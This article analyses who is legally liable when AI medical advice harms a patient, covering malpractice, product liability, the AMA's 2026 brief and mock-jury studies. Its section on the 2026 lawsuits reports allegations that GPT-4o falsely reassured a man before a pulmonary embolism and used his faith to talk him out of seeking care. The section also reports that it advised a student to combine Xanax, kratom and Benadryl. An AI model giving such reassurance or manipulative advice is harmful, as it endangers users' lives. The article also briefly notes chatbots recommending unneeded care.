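The United Kingdom has no equivalent law on AI. Its medicines and devices regulator treats medical software as a device, but much of that software still falls into the lowest risk class, where makers certify their own products. In England, NHS safety standards also require an organization that deploys health software to appoint a clinical safety officer. This registered clinician assesses, before launch, how the software could harm patients and how to prevent that harm. The officer doesn't read individual messages but could block a chatbot's launch until it asks every breathless patient about leg pain or swelling.

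## Who is answerable when AI advice harms a patient?

Suppose the man with the sore calf reads that he probably has a chest infection and stays at home. Two days later he collapses. He survives, but the clot has permanently damaged his heart, and he wants compensation. In the United States, whom he can sue and what he must prove depend largely on whether a physician was involved in giving the advice.

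### Malpractice and product liability

Patients bring malpractice claims against clinicians, and often also against the clinics that employ them. According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), a patient in the United States or Germany has to prove that the physician owed him a duty of care, that she breached it by falling short of the standard of care, and that the breach caused his injury. American juries usually decide whether the physician met that standard after hearing experts hired by each side, while German courts rely mostly on independent experts they appoint themselves.

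Causation may be the hardest part to prove after a blood clot. Even if the advice was plainly wrong, the man has to show that treatment two days earlier would probably have prevented the damage to his heart.

Product liability is a claim against the company that made or sold a product. The patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A chatbot's design can be defective if a safer one was practical, such as one that asks every breathless person about leg pain. A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger. For some of these claims, many states don't require proof that the company was careless. But judges developed the rules for physical goods, and courts haven't settled whether a chatbot counts as a product. Patients can also sue the company for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care.

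For prescription drugs and many medical devices, most states follow the learned intermediary doctrine. It lets a maker fulfill its duty to warn by informing the physician, who then decides what to tell the patient, because the physician knows the patient and the maker doesn't. It is unclear how far courts will extend the doctrine to AI. If they apply it to a chatbot whose developer warned physicians that it sometimes misses blood clots, a patient whose clot it missed would have no claim for failure to warn, even if he never saw the warning. He could still argue that the design was defective. A developer whose chatbot answers patients directly would probably get little protection from the doctrine, because there is no physician to inform.

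Developers can also protect themselves by contract. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article about the UK and Ireland, also found courts reluctant to hold developers liable. But Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms and society at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the United States are now concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do.

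### One wrong answer in three arrangements

The table shows the claims the man would most likely bring if the AI wrongly suggested a chest infection.

| | AI answers alone | Physician approves the AI's message | AI advises only the physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main defendant | The developer | The physician and her employer | The physician and her employer |
| Main theory | Product liability or negligence | Malpractice | Malpractice |
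| What he must prove about the mistake | A reasonable design or warning would have prevented it | A careful physician would not have approved the message | A careful physician would have looked for a clot |
| Likely defense | The chatbot is not a doctor, and he left out his leg | Nothing in the transcript suggested a clot | Her examination and decision were reasonable |

When a chatbot advises a patient with no physician involved, the case depends on whether the product was badly designed or lacked safeguards, as Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?* explains. If a clinic had sent the man to the chatbot, he could also sue the clinic for choosing or configuring it carelessly.

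The developer could argue that the man would have stayed at home anyway. People in the Oxford experiment who had no chatbot also underestimated how urgent their situation was. But the man can show a jury the chat, which may be good evidence against this if he wrote that he was thinking of going to hospital and the chatbot told him to wait.

**AI with a physician's approval.** As under Utah's draft law, the man's case against the physician is much stronger if the transcript mentioned his calf.

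If the AI never asked about his legs, the developer seems more at fault. But the developer could reply that a physician made the final decision, as in Alabama, and the physician could reply that she couldn't have known about the calf. The man could then lose against both, which is strange because the clinic added the physician to make him safer.

**AI that advises only the physician.** Here the physician met the man and could have pressed his calf herself, so she can't easily blame the AI for what she failed to notice. The developer probably has its strongest defense here. The AI's advice can also become evidence against the physician. If it had listed a pulmonary embolism and she had dismissed it, the record would show that she had been told of the possibility.

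AI may also change the standard of care. David Simon, a law professor quoted in Medical Economics (2025), expects this to happen gradually, starting in certain subspecialties. A physician who works without AI could then have to explain why she did not use a tool that most of her colleagues use. This could be unfair to small practices that can't afford the tools of a large hospital.

### The 2026 suits over ChatGPT's advice

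One of the first lawsuits over a chatbot's medical advice involves the imaginary man's condition. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. According to *AI in Health Care*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, he alleges that OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure.

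Winters says he consulted ChatGPT for months about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. He alleges that it told him to rest in a recliner and that he would need professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes (Quartz, 2026). Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) quotes a message telling him that his "recliner-based micro-recovery is exactly what's buying your future". He then had a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism. He also claims that ChatGPT drew on his religious faith while talking him out of going to hospital (The Next Web, *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*).

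Winters, a Florida pastor, accuses OpenAI of negligence and the unauthorized practice of medicine, according to MLex's *ChatGPT's advice led to nearly fatal health crisis, Florida pastor alleges* (2026). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor. That is a good defense against a malpractice claim, which requires a clinician's duty to a patient, but a weaker one against the claim of unauthorized practice, because Winters's complaint is that ChatGPT did a doctor's work without a license. A disclaimer may help the company, but a jury might give it less weight than several hundred messages of personal advice.

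Winters will also have to prove causation. He reported dizziness and unstable blood pressure, which have many causes, so the two sides could dispute whether a doctor would have found or prevented the clot. The case would be simpler if he had reported sudden breathlessness and a swollen leg, which point more clearly to a clot.

The Next Web describes this as reportedly the first case of its kind, but the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, had already sued OpenAI over drug advice in May. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), they allege that on the day of his fatal overdose, ChatGPT recommended combining the sedative Xanax with kratom, a plant product with opioid-like effects. They also allege that it suggested adding Benadryl, an allergy medicine that causes drowsiness.

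The family's claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and giving medical advice without a license, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen's Fatal Overdose*. The family says earlier versions of ChatGPT sometimes refused to answer questions about drug use, while GPT-4o gave more direct guidance. If they can prove this, it will help their design claim, because they can point to a safer version that OpenAI had already built.

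IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuit as Texas Couple Alleges ChatGPT Role* reports that OpenAI expressed sympathy and said the conversations involved an older version that is no longer available. That is relevant to how dangerous ChatGPT is now, but it doesn't show whether the older version was defective when Nelson used it.

No court had tested either family's allegations when these reports appeared. Even if both cases settle, they may change how companies design chatbots, since a company that expects to pay when its chatbot falsely reassures someone has a reason to make it send people to a doctor sooner. The company could also make the chatbot too cautious, and ChatGPT Health already recommended too much care to most people who could safely stay at home.

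### The reviewer as a crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system she barely controls. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when a complex system fails, blaming the nearest human operator can instead protect the technology and the company behind it.

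A physician who approves AI messages can easily end up in this position. The developer decides what the AI asks, and the hospital decides how many messages she must review. She may have only seconds for each one, and physicians with more time have missed planted errors. But her name is on the approval. If the man sues, his lawyer can show a jury the line in the transcript about his calf, which looks obviously important once everyone knows about the clot.

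The arrangement can also suit the hospital, which gets fast answers, and the developer, which can blame someone else, but not the physician or the patient. Many radiologists expect to be held responsible. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents thought the radiologist would be legally responsible for harm from AI, while another 41% favored sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

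The best reply is that a patient needs a named, licensed person to hold to account. Nonalgorithmic points out that other people can examine a physician, discipline her and ask her to explain a choice. They can fine a company or take away its license, but its software made the decision. A patient can also complain about a physician to a medical board without hiring a lawyer, and malpractice law gives him a familiar way to seek compensation.

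This is a strong reason to keep a physician who really makes the decision, but a much weaker reason to keep one who reviews the AI's advice in name only. If the man asks why nobody asked about his leg, a reviewer like that can only say that the AI didn't and that she failed to notice. The people who can explain why the question was missing work for the developer or configured the chatbot for the hospital. A named clinician responsible for the whole system, like the safety officers in England's NHS, could answer him better.

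The crumple zone argument also has limits. The physician had six minutes and a readable transcript, and she could have phoned the patient, so it is fair to blame her for ignoring his calf. If reviewers could never be liable, some would have less reason to read carefully.

### The AMA's division of responsibility

The AMA addressed this problem in a liability brief on October 29, 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that the brief divides responsibility according to "each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm." Under the brief, developers answer for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the clinical judgment they can meaningfully exercise. The AMA reasons that physicians can't be expected to protect patients from every failure of AI when much of its development and use is beyond their control (Vaidya,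 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

The man's case shows how this would work.

| What went wrong | Who should mainly answer for it |
|---|---|
| The AI recorded the calf pain, and a physician with enough time ignored it | The physician |
| The AI never asked a breathless man about his legs | The developer |
| The hospital gave the physician ten seconds per message | The hospital |
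| The hospital switched off a warning that the developer had supplied | The hospital |

This is better than blaming whoever acted last. It makes the party that could most easily have prevented the harm pay for it, which gives that party a reason to prevent it next time. But real cases will often combine several rows, and each defendant will have a reason to exaggerate the others' control.

Contracts can also undo the division. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, the brief targets vendors' indemnification clauses. Such a clause can require one party to cover another's legal losses. If a hospital has agreed to cover the developer's losses, a jury could blame the developer for the missing question and the hospital would still pay. The developer would have less financial reason to fix the omission.

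The AMA went further in November, Bettelheim reports, calling for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA wants organizations that require physicians to use a particular product to be responsible for any harmful errors that product causes.

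The AMA gives a sensible example, in which an AI recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete lab results or an outdated diagnosis and the physician can't check the inputs. But much depends on the words "as intended." If a hospital intends a physician to read each transcript before she approves the message, approving it unread is not the intended use. But if the hospital intends her only to click to approve, the shield could protect a kind of review that doesn't help patients.

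Shielding physicians from liability could also leave some patients worse off. A malpractice claim may be difficult, but the man would at least argue about what a careful physician does. To sue a developer, he may have to hire software experts and find out how the AI worked. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, warns that opaque systems make it hard to establish what caused an error. Any law that protects physicians should therefore make it easier for patients to recover damages from developers and hospitals, for example by requiring them to keep transcripts and performance records and hand them over.

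The AMA represents physicians, so its interest is obvious, but the other groups have interests too. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring AI. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

### What mock jurors decided

Most malpractice cases settle out of court, and few cases about current AI have reached a verdict. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues have therefore tested how ordinary people might judge such cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes their first experiment, in which more than 1,300 adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in a patient's chest. The 652 who read the brain case each received one of five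 versions at random.

| What the mock jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI flagged it, and jurors learned how often its alarms are false | 48.8% |

The radiologist missed the same bleed in every scenario. When the AI had caught it, the share of jurors siding against him was about 17 percentage points higher than when no AI was used. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty." It disappeared when jurors learned about the AI's false alarms, probably because they could see why a radiologist might reasonably dismiss an alert.

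The AI's correct answer hurt the radiologist more than its mistake helped. With only about 130 people in each group, the fall from 56.3% to 50% could be chance. If jurors think the same way about written advice, a physician who approves the message about a chest infection would face about as much legal risk as one who made that mistake alone. A physician who overruled an AI that suspected a clot would face much more.

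The second experiment tested whether the radiologist could reduce the penalty by working differently. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a 50-year-old emergency patient whose brain scan the AI correctly flagged as abnormal. The radiologist found no bleeding, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. Half of the 282 participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist had looked at it twice, before and after seeing the AI's result.

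Of the 142 jurors who read about a single look, 106 (about 75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (53%) who read about two looks. This is a large difference, given that the second look didn't help the patient. However, the radiologist who looked twice also formed his own opinion before seeing the AI's, so we can't tell which of these the jurors valued.

Participants in both experiments did not hear expert witnesses, follow a judge's instructions or argue with other jurors, and any of these could change a verdict. The exact percentages are therefore poor predictors of real verdicts, but the differences between groups are informative because each participant read a randomly assigned version.

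### Why physicians might defer to the AI

A physician who knows about the AI penalty has a reason to follow an alarm she believes is false. She will probably face no consequences for ordering an unnecessary scan, but if she dismisses the alarm and is wrong, the patient's lawyer can show that the AI was right. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," said Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Her caution causes the patient anxiety and leads to further tests, which raise healthcare costs for everyone.

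Suppose 19 of every 20 of an AI's blood clot alarms are false. A physician who acts on all of them orders 19 unnecessary scans for each clot she finds. That many scans may be worth it to find a pulmonary embolism, which can kill within hours, but not to find a harmless cyst, and fear of a lawsuit won't help her tell these cases apart.

Jurors may also favor physicians who agree with the AI about treatment. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated an experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) with new participants in 2023 and 2024. The participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after a physician gave her either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one. An AI had recommended one of the doses, and the physician had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the physician's decision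 was, from 1 to 7.

| Dose given | Did the AI recommend it? | 1,202 US adults | 248 German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | No | 4.74 | 5.31 |

The American adults gave ratings 0.42 points higher when the AI agreed with the physician, whichever dose the physician gave, but only 0.29 points higher when the physician gave the standard dose. The German physicians, who resemble the experts that German courts appoint, rated a nonstandard dose as highly as the standard one when the AI had recommended it. These differences are modest and the ratings were mostly favorable, so they may not change many verdicts. But they challenge the older worry that physicians will ignore good, unconventional advice from AI because they could be held liable for following it.

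Some physicians already feel this pressure. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used AI to look for brain bleeds. About 32% felt legally vulnerable if they overrode it, although only 3% trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. One wrote that it "could potentially 'frame' me." Some also worried about AI results that arrived after they had signed their report. So a physician can defer to an AI she doesn't trust, and training her to be more skeptical wouldn't remove her legal reason to agree with it.

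The survey measured feelings and the mock-jury studies measured jurors' opinions, so none of them shows how often physicians change a decision for fear of a lawsuit. Deferring to the AI can help patients when it is more accurate than the physician, but her legal risk depends more on whether she agreed with the AI than on how reliable it is.

Hospitals could reduce the pressure by measuring how often their AI raises false alarms, so that a physician's lawyer can give a jury the figure. They could also have physicians record their own opinion before they see the AI's. This takes time but, if the second experiment is right, would make physicians easier to defend in court as well as less likely to be misled.
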